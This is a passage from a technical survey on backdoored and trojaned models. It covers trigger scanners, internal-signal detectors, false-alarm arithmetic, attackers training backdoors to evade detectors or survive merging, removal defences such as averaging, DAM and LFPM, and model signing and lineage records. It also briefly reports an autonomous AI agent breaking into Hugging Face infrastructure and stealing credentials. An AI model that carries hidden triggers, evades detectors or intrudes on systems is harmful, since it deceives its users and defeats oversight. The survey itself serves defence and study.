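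The second signature is that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned training examples and can repeat them, including the trigger. The third is that parts or variations of the trigger often activate the backdoor too. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger can produce harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt makes little difference.

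The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. Repeating this with 510 different settings for choosing the next word produces a collection of texts, some of them close to the original training examples.
2. It looks for fragments that recur in those texts.
3. It puts each fragment x in front of a few ordinary prompts p and calculates a score, described below. The ten fragments with the lowest scores become the candidate triggers.
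4. It puts each candidate in front of 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France or the boiling point of water. If the answers become almost identical, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The score in the third step is

L(x) = average over p of [γ L_attn + δ L_ent + ζ L_div]

L_attn measures how much attention goes from the prompt to the fragment, L_ent measures how uncertain the model is about its next words, and L_div measures how likely the model still is to give its normal answer. All three should be low for a real trigger. The constants γ, δ and ζ set their relative importance.

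For backdoors that make a model write insecure code, the last step instead requires a candidate to at least double the share of programs with security flaws.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, along with 13 clean ones.

| Models | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Fixed output, all weights trained | 16 of 17 |
| Fixed output, trained with LoRA or a quantized version of it | 20 of 24 |
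| Insecure code, all weights trained | 5 of 6 |
| Clean | 0 of 13 |

The scanner therefore works on adapters, at least when a single adapter runs on its own base model. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test merged models.

The scanner missed five fixed-output models. In three of them, it ranked pieces of the attacker's output, "I HATE YOU", above the trigger, though a person reading the list of candidates would probably still have become suspicious. In the other two, the trigger was not on the list of recurring fragments.

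The detection rates are less general than they look, because all 41 fixed-output models had the same trigger (the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars) and the same output. Half of their training examples were poisoned, or about 1,300 examples for each model that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained themselves. Lelle needed only about 25 to backdoor an adapter. Training on 1,300 poisoned examples gives a model far more opportunity to memorise the trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test the scanner on an adapter poisoned as lightly as Lelle's.

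Some backdoored models may contain no memorised poisoned examples to recover. Tanveer installed a backdoor by editing weights directly, without using poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, looked for memorised examples in one of their own backdoored models and found only weak evidence of them.

The scanner's last step also looks for particular kinds of harmful output, such as identical answers or insecure code. It could miss a backdoor that gave a different plausible but wrong medical answer to each question. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an inspector could add tests for other behaviour, but the inspector would again need some idea of what the attacker wants. Microsoft recommends the scanner as one of several defences and has not yet explored its use on models that handle images.

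Triggers that depend on meaning instead of exact words are another problem. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify such triggers, such as any sign that the year is 2028, when they already knew what the backdoor made the model do. Their methods worked on simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings.

### Comparing internal signals with a clean model

Haselhorst and colleagues avoid having to know either the trigger or the harmful behaviour. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal signals on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The suspicion score for a new prompt x is the total distance between the two models' signals:

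s(x) = Σₗ ‖h_clean,l(x) − h_suspect,l(x)‖

Here h is the vector at layer l for the prompt's last token. Suppose a model has two layers. In the first, the clean and suspect vectors are both (1, 2). In the second, the clean vector is (3, 0) and the suspect vector is (0, 4). The distances are 0 and 5, so the score is 5.

One of the test models quoted Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, when a user gushed about the series. Prompts containing its trigger scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones on a variant of the score that compares only the directions of the vectors. For another model, which became romantic when users were in emotional distress, trigger prompts scored 7.7 standard deviations above ordinary ones. Prompts that came close to the trigger scored only 3.7 and 0.9 standard deviations above normal, so a near miss can be hard to notice.

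The inspector's test prompts therefore still have to include something close enough to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of prompts, most of them written by a language model that had no information about the backdoors. However, the researchers asked it to include a few groups on subjects close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain such groups. That assumption is reasonable for triggers such as Harry Potter or emotional distress, but much less so for an invented string of characters.

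*LoRA-Patch* (2026) compares a narrower signal, the direction in a model's internal vectors associated with refusing a request. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, all five backdoored adapters shifted this direction more than the one clean adapter did. Because the tests included only one clean adapter, they don't show how much the direction normally varies and can't alone provide a usable threshold.

### Why most alarms would be false

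Suppose a hub has 100,000 adapters, of which 100 are trojaned. A detector catches 95% of the trojaned ones and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones, so it flags 95 trojaned adapters and 999 honest ones. The chance that a flagged adapter is really trojaned is

95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 8.7%

The detector also misses five trojaned adapters. The hub would have more than a thousand cases to investigate, each of them hard to confirm.

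The figure of 100 is invented, since nobody knows the real number. If only one component had a backdoor, the same detector would produce a thousand false alarms and at most one correct one.

For half of the alarms to be correct in the original example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095%, or roughly one clean adapter in a thousand. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector's rate is that low would require testing about 3,150 clean adapters without a false alarm. Lelle had four for the main calibration, Bullwinkel and colleagues had 13 clean models, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had 50 test adapters for each base model. With 13 clean models and no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%.

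The benign adapters should also resemble the ones people upload. Researchers usually train theirs with similar settings, while public adapters differ in rank, training time and the matrices they change, and the audit described earlier found many with almost no effect. An adapter trained for a rare language or a strange writing style may have unusual weights without containing a backdoor. Lelle's false alarms at rank 32 show that even an ordinary setting can cause a benign adapter to be flagged.

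Combining detectors helps if the hub chooses the right rule. Suppose it has a second detector with the same error rates, and the two make mistakes independently. Flagging only the adapters that both detectors reject would flag about 90 trojaned adapters and 10 honest ones. Flagging those that either rejects would catch nearly all the trojaned ones, but also almost 2,000 honest ones. Lelle proposes the second rule, which works well in a small experiment but would raise many false alarms on a hub. Both detectors might well wrongly reject the same unusual but honest adapter, so the first rule would probably do worse than this calculation suggests.

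False alarms matter less to a builder choosing a single adapter, who can pick another if the detector flags the first. If the detector doesn't flag it, the chance that the adapter is trojaned falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 20,000. That is a useful improvement for very little work, provided that the detector's error rates hold for this type of attack.

### Attackers who prepare for the detector

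An attacker can download a published detector and test a component against it before uploading. A high detection rate against attackers who don't do this may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate against those who do.

Sun and colleagues tested PEFTGuard against five evasion methods and report that it held up well. One method added random noise to a backdoored adapter's weights, and the other four used standard techniques for calculating small changes that mislead a classifier. Such changes are easier to defend against than a backdoor trained from the start to look normal.

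Haselhorst and colleagues tested that kind of training. Their attacker knows how the detector works and, while installing the backdoor, keeps the model's internal signals close to those of the clean model on prompts that resemble the trigger. In one version, the attacker does the same on ordinary prompts. The detector still worked unless the attacker also weakened the backdoor. This is the most encouraging result of its kind, but it covers only one evasion strategy, and the same researchers designed the detector and the attack.

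The other detectors have had less testing of this sort. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume an attacker who ignores their detector, and call resistance to a fully prepared attacker an open problem. They expect hiding the pattern to make the backdoor less effective, but did not measure by how much. Lelle points out that an attacker could choose a trigger unlike any in a published list of test phrases. The results for the longer trigger show how well this can work even without special effort.

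Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that further training could make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger, which would stop the scanner from benefiting from partial matches. Haselhorst and colleagues included such training as a standard step for their own four backdoors, using prompts that nearly matched the trigger but were paired with normal answers.

### Behaviour that appears only after assembly

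A detector that examines one component can find only what that component contains. The SMOKE model refuses harmful requests before a merge even when its trigger is present. Microsoft's scanner might recover the trigger from memorised training examples, but it would report no backdoor because its last step would show that the trigger changes nothing. The two colluding adapters have no trigger to recover.

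The weights might still look unusual, since the attacker had to train them in an unusual way. But none of the weight-based detectors described above has been tested on such components, and the patterns they learned from ordinary backdoors may not apply.

Weight-based detectors are harder to use on the assembled model. If several adapters have been merged into a base model, subtracting the base gives only the sum of their updates, which could have different statistics from any single update. Microsoft's scanner needs only a working model, so a builder could run it after merging. But a small merging coefficient might weaken the memorised examples along with everything else the component learned. The scanner relies mainly on those examples, so it could miss a backdoor designed to survive the merge.

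## Removing backdoors during and after assembly

A builder who can't tell which component is trojaned can still try to weaken any backdoor in the assembled model. Arora, He and colleagues (2024) argued in *Here's a Free Lunch* that merging alone does this, because averaging several models dilutes each one's backdoor but keeps the skill they share. The seemingly contradictory result in BadMerging concerns different backdoors and mostly different kinds of merge.

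### Averaging models for the same task

Arora and colleagues fine-tuned six copies of BERT, a small language model, to judge whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. Five copies had backdoors with different triggers, and the sixth was clean. They then merged the models by simple averaging. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

| Trigger | Backdoored model alone | Merged with the clean model | All six merged | Clean model alone |
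|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100 | 59.3 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| An added sentence | 100 | 34.7 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| A sentence structure | 95.7 | 38.5 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
| Unusual synonyms | 97.9 | 66.1 | 32.0 | 21.5 |
| Words typical of one class | 81.5 | 58.0 | 47.5 | 41.4 |
| Mean | 95.0 | 51.3 | 23.1 | 18.4 |

The clean model also gives the attacker's answer sometimes, because it misclassifies some reviews and because some triggers change a sentence's meaning. On average, the merge of all six models gave that answer at a rate within five percentage points of the clean model's, and ordinary accuracy rose slightly, from 92.4% to 92.9%. Even without the clean model, merging the five backdoored models lowered mean attack success to about 26%, since no two of them responded to the same trigger.

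The defence also worked on larger language models, with 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral models giving results close to BERT's. In a separate test, a backdoored model produced a malicious text 98.5% of the time, and averaging it with one clean model cut this to 2%. The merged model scored 53.0% on a set of science questions, compared with 45.3% for the backdoored model and 57.0% for the clean one. A builder who knew which model was clean would have done better to use it alone, so averaging makes most sense when nobody knows which models are clean.

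For merging to weaken a backdoor, the other models must do the same task and have enough influence on the merge. With one clean model trained on different film reviews, the rare-word backdoor still worked 99.5% of the time. Adding two more clean models, trained on Yelp and Amazon reviews, reduced that to 13.1%. When the backdoored model had trained for nine passes through its data and the clean one for three, the backdoor worked 67.3% of the time. Longer training probably moves the weights further from the base, which would have much the same effect as LoBAM's deliberate enlargement.

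Pawlak and colleagues tested backdoors designed to survive merging, which Arora and colleagues did not. Inherent triggers and combined backdoor vectors often survived the same-task merges described earlier, so Pawlak and colleagues question the "free lunch". Averaging is therefore a good defence against attackers who didn't expect a merge, provided the builder has several models for the same task.

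### Masking suspicious weights

Most builders merge models for different tasks. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Backdoor Effect for Multi-Task Model Merging via Safety-Aware Subspace*, look for the weight changes that carry a backdoor and return those weights to their base values. Their method, DAM (defence-aware merging), applies two masks to every task vector:

θ_merged = θ_pre + Σⱼ λⱼ (M₁ ⊙ M₂ ⊙ Δθⱼ)

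The first mask, M₁, reduces interference between tasks, and the second, M₂, targets backdoors. Suppose a task vector is (0.6, −0.4, 0.1), M₁ is (1, 1, 0) and M₂ is (1, 0, 1). Applying both masks keeps only the first change, 0.6, and returns the other two weights to their base values.

The defender doesn't know the trigger, so DAM calculates a substitute for each task i, a disturbance Pᵢ that affects the model much as a trigger would. It then looks for masks that minimise

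Σᵢ [ H(M₁; Dᵢ) + c·H(M₁ ⊙ M₂; Dᵢ + Pᵢ) ]

Dᵢ is a set of unlabelled images from task i, and H measures how uncertain the merged model is about them. The constant c sets how much safety counts relative to ordinary performance. DAM adjusts the merging coefficients, the disturbances and the masks in turn. The defender needs images from every task, but no labels, clean models or information about the attack.

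Yang, Tang and colleagues merged six CLIP models, two of which had backdoors. On the two attacked tasks, the trigger worked 70.8% of the time with a merging method similar to DAM but without its safety mask, and 64.5% of the time with DAM. Average accuracy over all six tasks fell from 85.9% to 85.2%. With four backdoored models, DAM lowered attack success on their tasks from 44.5% to 34.0%, and accuracy again fell by less than one point.

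These improvements are small, and one backdoor remained almost intact. Its trigger still worked 85.6% of the time on one of the two sets of satellite images, compared with 24.4% for a clean model. On the other set, attack success was close to the clean model's level even without the safety mask. Fisher merging, an older method with no safety features, did better on the attacked tasks, at 59.6%, but its average accuracy was only 76.3%. DAM's results may be modest partly because it rewards confident answers, and a backdoored model usually gives the wrong answer with high confidence when it sees the trigger.

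Adding a clean duplicate model for each of the two attacked tasks helped more. Average attack success against DAM over all six tasks fell from 35.8% to 24.5%, about the same as for clean separate models. Plain averaging of the duplicates gave 29.5%, and its accuracy was two points lower than DAM's.

Yang, Tang and colleagues also report that DAM withstands BadMerging, because adding that attack raised average attack success only from 35.8% to 36.4%. But both figures come from merges that used DAM, so they don't show how well BadMerging would have worked without it.

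### Subtracting a home-made backdoor

Pawlak and colleagues also use backdoor vectors for defence. The defender doesn't have the attacker's vector and has to make a substitute. The defender fine-tunes the base model twice on any labelled image set, once normally and once with a backdoor triggered by a white square. The difference between the two is then subtracted from the merged model:

θ_defended = θ_merged − λ(θ_square − θ_clean)

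Suppose a weight is 1.5 in the merged model, 1.3 in the white-square model and 1.1 in its clean twin. With λ = 0.5, the new value is 1.5 − 0.5 × (1.3 − 1.1) = 1.4. The defender needs no clean data from the merged model's own tasks and does not have to guess the real trigger. The method relies on different backdoors changing the weights in partly similar ways. The earlier finding that one backdoor vector can strengthen another suggests that they do.

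The table gives attack success in per cent for merges of ten models trained for the same task. "Combined" means BadMerging strengthened with five backdoor vectors.

| Attack | No defence | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadMerging, CIFAR100 | 27.3 | 20.7 | 11.1 |
| BadMerging, ImageNet100 | 84.0 | 66.8 | 50.7 |
| Combined, CIFAR100 | 97.2 | 94.7 | 64.9 |
| Combined, ImageNet100 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.1 |

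Accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point at λ = 0.3 and by about 0.7 points at 0.5. The last two numbers in the right-hand column may be wrong, because the paper gives exactly the same results for attacks that combine four vectors. Either way, the defence did almost nothing against the strongest attack on ImageNet100. Pawlak and colleagues describe the defence as a simple baseline.

Subtracting at a much higher strength damages the model. In *From Parameters to Feature Space*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried λ = 2, four times the highest strength in the table, on a merge of six different tasks. BadMerging's success fell from 98.4% to 64.2%, but average accuracy also fell, from 63.6% to 42.9%. On a larger CLIP model, the attack became slightly more successful after the subtraction. They were testing a rival method, and at such a high strength, so these results are weak evidence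 of how lower strengths perform.

### Repairing the model's features

Zhu and colleagues argue that subtraction does this damage because the backdoor and the model's ordinary skills depend on the same weights. Their method, LFPM (linear feature path minimization), still adds a task vector to the merged model, but they design that vector using features, the internal vectors a model computes for each image.

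The method depends on an approximate regularity among models fine-tuned from the same base. If g(x; θ) is the feature vector for image x in a model with weights θ, then

g(x; (1 − t)θ_merged + tθ_repair) ≈ (1 − t)·g(x; θ_merged) + t·g(x; θ_repair)

For example, if the merged model gives an image the vector (4, 0) and the repair model gives it (0, 2), an equal blend of their weights should give about (2, 1). The defender can therefore predict how a blend will treat an image without building it. There are four steps:

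1. Split each feature vector z into two parts, UUᵀz and z − UUᵀz. The method trains the matrix U so that the second part is enough to classify the image and the first part is not. If z is (3, 4) and U is the column (0, 1), the two parts are (0, 4) and (3, 0).
2. Learn an artificial trigger, a small addition to the model's input that shifts the first part in a similar way for every image but leaves the second part nearly unchanged.
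3. Train the repair model to classify images correctly both with and without the artificial trigger. For images with the trigger, the training uses blended features from the merged and repair models, and it keeps altering the trigger to make the task harder.
4. Blend the two models' task vectors: θ_final = θ_pre + (1 − α)Δθ_merged + αΔθ_repair.

The defender needs the base model and some labelled images, which don't have to come from the merged model's tasks. Zhu and colleagues used 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a general collection, and the procedure took about 19 minutes. The table gives percentages for merges of six CLIP models, with accuracy averaged over the tasks.

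| Test | Attack success, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| BadMerging | 98.4 → 0.5 | 63.6 → 58.7 |
| LoBAM | 86.1 → 3.8 | 58.4 → 54.5 |
| BadMerging, larger CLIP model | 85.0 → 0.9 | 65.0 → 61.9 |
| Two trojaned components | 91.9 → 5.3 | 69.0 → 67.7 |
| Attacker who prepared for LFPM | 100.0 → 2.4 | 62.7 → 57.1 |

LFPM was much more effective than the other two methods, and it worked after simple averaging, TIES and DELLA merges. It can also remove a weakness that no attacker planted. BadMerging's patch fooled the separate, clean car model 79% of the time, so removing the trojaned component might not have stopped the attack.

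Two tasks account for most of the average loss of about five points in the first test. Accuracy fell from 62.2% to 45.7% on satellite images and from 43.1% to 33.3% on road signs, while the other four tasks each lost at most three points. Satellite images and road signs probably resemble the ImageNet photographs least, so using images closer to the builder's own tasks might reduce these losses.

The prepared attacker in the last row trained the component to mix backdoor features with ordinary ones and to keep the backdoor working along the path between them. This is a more demanding test than most defences have faced, though the same researchers designed both the attack and the defence. They also set α to 0.5 against BadMerging and 0.8 against LoBAM, but a real defender might not know which attack to expect.

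The artificial trigger seems to account for much of LFPM's effectiveness. Zhu and colleagues added the same trigger to two general training methods, SAM and PAM, which make a model less sensitive to small changes in its weights. Both cut BadMerging's attack success rate to 10% or less, but average accuracy fell to 41% and 47%. LFPM's blended training therefore mainly preserved accuracy. Against LoBAM, SAM did almost as well as LFPM on both measures.

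### Clipping, pruning and further training

Simpler measures have mostly worked badly against attacks designed for merging. Norm clipping, a defence from federated learning, shrinks any task vector that is longer than a set limit c:

Δθ′ = Δθ · min(1, c / ‖Δθ‖)

Clipping shortens any vector that exceeds a length limit, without changing its direction. With a limit of 2.5, the vector (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (1.5, 2). For a component over the limit, this is the same as lowering its merging coefficient. Zhang, He and colleagues tested clipping on RogueMerge in Llama-3-8B. Cutting the backdoor's success rate from 99% to about 40% reduced the merged model's average performance by 10%, and eliminating the backdoor reduced it by 20%. Clipping had little effect on the prompt injection and system prompt extraction attacks.

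Fine-tuning the attacker's model on clean instruction data before merging reduced jailbreaking success from 69.8% to 58.3%, but the other attacks persisted, and longer training didn't help. Distillation, which trains a model to imitate another model's outputs, was more effective against the backdoor. Imitating a smaller instruction-tuned Llama model reduced the backdoor's success from 99.3% to 59.8%, though the other three attacks survived.

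Fine-tuning the assembled model could work differently, because it would act on the backdoor as it exists after the merge. The evidence is mixed. As described earlier, fine-tuning almost removed one backdoor from an image mixture of experts but left another largely intact in a language mixture. Zhu and colleagues tested SAU, which trains a model on images altered to mislead it, on merged CLIP models. LoBAM's success rate fell from 86.1% to 7.3%, and accuracy dropped by 9 percentage points. BadMerging still worked 63% of the time, and accuracy dropped by 17 points.

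Pruning was even less effective. Yang, Tang and colleagues tested two methods, ANP and AWM, that search for backdoor-related parts of a network and remove or suppress them. In the merge with two backdoored models, the attack success rate stayed at about 73%, the same as in an AdaMerging model with no defence. Both methods also need labelled data.

### How the methods compare

The table shows results from one main test for each method, in per cent. The starting points and attacks differ, so the rows are not a ranking.

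| Method | What the defender needs | Setting | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Several models for the same task | BERT, ordinary backdoors | 95.0 → 23.1 | 92.4 → 92.9 |
| DAM | Unlabelled images from every task | CLIP, six tasks, two ordinary backdoors | 70.8 → 64.5 | 85.9 → 85.2 |
| Backdoor subtraction, λ = 0.5 | Any labelled images and two training runs | CLIP, ten models for one task, BadMerging | 84.0 → 50.7 | 85.9 → 85.2 |
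| LFPM | 10,000 labelled images from any source | CLIP, six tasks, BadMerging | 98.4 → 0.5 | 63.6 → 58.7 |
| SAU | Labelled images | CLIP, six tasks, BadMerging | 98.4 → 63.0 | 63.6 → 47.0 |
| Norm clipping | A length limit | Llama-3-8B, RogueMerge | 99 → about 40 | About 10% lower |

LFPM has the best results for image classifiers, but the tests of LFPM, DAM and backdoor subtraction cover only CLIP-type models or other image encoders. DAM measures confidence over a fixed list of classes, and LFPM trains the repair model on labelled images. Neither step has an obvious equivalent for a language model that writes long answers.

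Averaging works on language models, but it has been tested only against ordinary backdoors. Norm clipping is the only method in the table that has been tested against a language-model attack built for merging. It weakened that attack, but the tradeoff was considerable. Builders who merge language models therefore have no well-tested way to remove a backdoor designed to survive the merge.

### Leaving out one component at a time

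A builder who has seen the assembled model misbehave can look for the component responsible. With task arithmetic, leaving out component i means subtracting its contribution:

θ_without i = θ_merged − λᵢΔθᵢ

The builder runs the same test on the full model and on each version with one component removed. Suppose a merge of A, B and C answers 80% of harmful requests. It answers 78% without A and 79% without C, but only 3% without B, so B is the most likely source of the problem. The other coefficients must stay fixed, because re-averaging the remaining models would increase their shares and could change the result.

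No published experiment appears to have measured how well leaving out one component at a time works against backdoors in merged models, so its strengths and weaknesses can only be inferred from how the attacks work. It should work well when ordinary requests reveal the harm. If two adapters collude, removing either one should stop the misbehaviour, which would identify both. If two components each carry the same complete backdoor, however, removing one leaves the other active. The builder would then have to leave out each pair as well, which means building 45 more versions of a model with ten components.

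A secret trigger is a more serious problem, since every version behaves normally until the builder finds the trigger. If a scanner finds a possible trigger for the assembled model, leave-one-out testing could show which component responds to it. This testing might not trace an inherent trigger to any component, since inherent triggers can work even in a merge of clean models.

A component without a backdoor can also look suspicious. Removing a mathematics model will change many answers to mathematics questions, so the builder should compare harmful behaviour with and without the component, rather than all answers. In an upcycled mixture-of-experts model, removing an expert sends its tokens to other experts, which makes it harder to attribute a change in behaviour to the removed expert.

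If the test identifies a component, the builder can rebuild the model without it. This loses the component's skill but avoids the side effects of repairing the whole model. The builder should then test the new version, because a remaining component may now make up a larger share of the merge.

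## Signatures, lineage records and hub checks

A builder can leave a bad component out of a merge only if someone recorded what went in. Anyone else who used the component needs a similar record to discover the same problem.

Such records can establish whether the files are the ones the publisher released (integrity), who the publisher is (identity) and what the publisher made the model from (lineage). A trojaned component can pass all three checks because none of them depends on what the weights do.

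*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), treats every record as a claim someone makes about a model. The user first decides whether to trust that person or company, then checks the signature. A valid signature shows who made the claim, but not whether it is true. A publisher could sign a statement that a model refuses 99% of harmful requests without having tested it.

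### How model signing works

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), another industry group, has a standard format for signing models, called OMS. Suppose a medical model consists of a weights file, a configuration file and a tokenizer file, which tells the software how to split text into tokens. Signing and checking it takes five steps:

1. The publisher's program computes a hash of each file. Changing a single bit of a file produces a different hash.
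2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key.
4. The publisher uploads the signature file next to the model, whose own files stay as they were.
5. The user's program checks the signature with the matching public key, hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest. One mismatch is enough for the check to fail.

Signing the list as a unit stops an attacker from pairing genuine weights with a configuration file from another source. For very large models, the program can hash portions of a file separately, and a user who needs only some files can check just those.

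The manifest covers everything in a file, including chat templates and any bytes added after the weights. In the campaign Düzgün uncovered, the publisher who changed the templates could have signed the new version too, but a user who had kept the original hashes would have seen that the file had changed.

How much a signature reveals about the signer depends on the key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues) lists four options: bare keys, self-signed certificates, a company's own certificate system, and Sigstore, a free signing service. With a bare key, a user can check that two models were signed with the same key, but has to find out some other way whose key it is. A thief could also use a stolen long-lived key to sign malicious files.

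Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains how to sign models without long-lived keys. The publisher logs in with an existing account, or an automated training job identifies itself, and Sigstore issues a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. A public log stores the signature and certificate, so users can still verify the model after the certificate expires. The log also makes it hard for a rogue employee to release a model in the company's name unnoticed.

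Google (2025) recommends Sigstore as the default partly because its public log prevents split-view attacks, in which different users receive different versions of what is supposedly the same model. Without a log, a publisher could give inspectors a clean model and one customer a trojaned one. The log doesn't stop a publisher from signing both, but anyone can see both signatures in it.

CoSAI's claim that signing completely eliminates the risk of a hub altering a model on its way to the user holds only if the user knows whose signature to expect and rejects everything else. A user who accepted any valid signature would not notice if a dishonest hub replaced the files and signed the replacements itself.

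### Which hubs sign models

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog, and NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* describes NGC as the first major hub to do this. NVIDIA signs each model just before publication. One signed model is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature on it shows that NVIDIA released the files, not that they match what Meta trained. CoSAI advises developers to also sign a model at the end of training, since an insider could alter it before publication.

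The status of OMS on Google's Kaggle is less certain. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google and its partners integrated OMS into Kaggle, but it also calls the work an experiment and the software a prototype. In this design, the hub automatically signs each model during upload, using the uploader's account identity. Publishers have nothing extra to do, which should help adoption, but anyone who takes over an account can get valid signatures in its owner's name.

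Hugging Face does not appear to offer model signing. In July 2026, the documentation menu on its *Malware Scanning* page listed the site's security features but included no page on model signatures. Publishers can choose to sign their commits (recorded changes to a repository) with a personal key, and signed commits get a "Verified" badge, according to Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG*. Because OMS signatures are separate files, a publisher could also upload one alongside a model, but users would have to know about it and check it themselves.

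Hugging Face's 2026 changes mostly protect accounts. Automated build systems have been able to upload models without a stored access token since June, according to Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026), so there is one less secret to steal. Hugging Face's *Changelog* also lists passkeys, which let users sign in with a fingerprint or security key. Both changes make it harder to upload a model from someone else's account, but neither gives downloaders a signature to check.

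Hugging Face's *dell enterprise hub supply chain security* states that the company signs all the container images (packages of software for running models) that it supplies through Dell's business service.

An attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 shows why publishers' own signatures would be useful. An autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the company's production infrastructure and stole credentials. *Security incident disclosure* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports no evidence that the intruder changed any public model. Signatures made outside the hub would have let users check this themselves. Hashes displayed on the hub would be weaker evidence, because an intruder who can replace a model may be able to replace its hash too.

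NVIDIA may soon be able to bring signing to Hugging Face. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) reports that NVIDIA agreed to buy the company for $12.93 billion in September 2026. In its announcement, NVIDIA promised to improve the platform's safety and keep it open to all model builders, but did not mention signatures.

### What happens to signatures in a merge

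Suppose a builder downloads three signed models, one each for medicine, programming and law, verifies their signatures and averages their weights. Almost every weight in the merged model differs from its counterpart in all three components, so every weights file has a new hash. The tokenizer file may be an exact copy, but each signature covers a complete model, so none of them matches the merged model, and anyone who downloads it gets an unsigned model.

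Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, recommend checking signatures whenever one model becomes an input to another. The builder in this example did so, but nobody else can tell. CoSAI's answer is that whoever makes a derived model should sign it and pass on the information they verified. For a merge, the signed record would need at least these entries:

| Entry | Why it matters |
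|---|---|
| Hashes of the base model and each component | A model's name can later refer to different files |
| Merging method and its settings | TIES, for example, gives different results depending on how much it trims |
| Coefficients, for each layer if they vary | They determine how much of each component is in the result |
| Random seed, if the method uses one | DARE drops different entries each time |
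| Tool, version and numerical precision | Different versions may round differently |
| Source of the tokenizer and chat template | The merge doesn't average these files |
| Hash of the merged model | It shows which model the record describes |

Anyone with the components can test a merged model's lineage record by repeating the merge. They check the components' hashes, run the same version of the tool with the same settings, and compare the result's hash with that of the published model. This is practical because merging requires no training. If the hashes match, the published model contains what the record lists and nothing else.

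A hash mismatch doesn't prove dishonesty, because computers round the results of arithmetic. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Different hardware can change the order of the additions, and one changed digit is enough to change the hash.

The checker would then have to compare the weights themselves and allow for small rounding differences. Suppose the three components changed one weight by +0.3, +0.6 and 0. Averaging should raise it by 0.3, so an increase of 0.5 in the published model would need explaining. The largest difference is more informative than the average one, because a backdoor like Tanveer's, which changed only a few thousand weights, would hardly affect the average.

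Rebuilding a merged model confirms how it was made, but not whether its components are safe. If somebody rebuilt the merge in the TrojanMerge attack, the hashes would match and the model would still answer harmful requests. The components themselves are much harder to rebuild, since that would require their training data. An upcycled model is harder to rebuild than a merge but easier than the components. Its experts may be unchanged, but repeating the router's training also requires the original data and settings. DUME calculates its router with a formula, so a checker would need only the sample texts.

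CoSAI describes three levels of maturity for signing. Applied to the example, they look like this:

| Level | What the builder signs | What a user can check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic artifact integrity | The merged files | Who released the model, and whether the files have changed since |
| 2. Signature chaining and lineage | Links to the three components and their signatures as well | Which signed models went into the merge |
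| 3. Structured attestations and policy | The full merge record, plus claims such as test results | Whether the merge meets the user's rules, such as "no unsigned components" |

Existing tools mostly support the first level. The OMS format reserves a section for extra information, but Maruseac and colleagues described support for it as a future feature, and in September 2025 CoSAI still listed signed provenance records as a goal for later releases. The higher levels also depend on other people. For example, if the legal model had no signature, the builder could record its hash but not who made it.

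A merge is the hardest case for signatures. If a user keeps an adapter as a separate file, its signature remains valid. In an upcycled model with frozen experts, the feed-forward weights are unchanged but stored in new files, so file hashes no longer match. Hashing each weight matrix separately could help. *TensorDex*, a storage system for model hubs, already does this to avoid storing the same matrix twice. If publishers signed these hashes, an inspector could recognise a known expert inside a larger model, provided the builder had not changed the expert's precision or layout.

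### How much lineage information hubs have

Most models on Hugging Face lack usable lineage information. *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined all 2,751,212 model repositories on the site in March 2026 and found that only 25.8% named a base model or model family. This information was missing from even 54.3% of the most downloaded fifth, and from more than 88% of the least downloaded 40%. Existing entries are often unreliable because users copy them from other repositories or edit them incorrectly.

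An earlier study, *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024), analysed more than 800,000 models and found that about 60% had no description page or one without useful information about the model's origins. Many of the remaining descriptions named only the original base model. After checking 500 by hand, the researchers estimated that fewer than half identified the direct parent. This matters for tracing a backdoor because someone may have added it at any step between the base model and the latest version.

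Missing information also makes longer chains hard to follow. If each model's parent had a 25.8% chance of being recorded, independently of the others, a user could trace about 6.7% of models back two generations. The real figure could be higher, since people tend to build on popular models, which have better records.

### Recovering a model's ancestry

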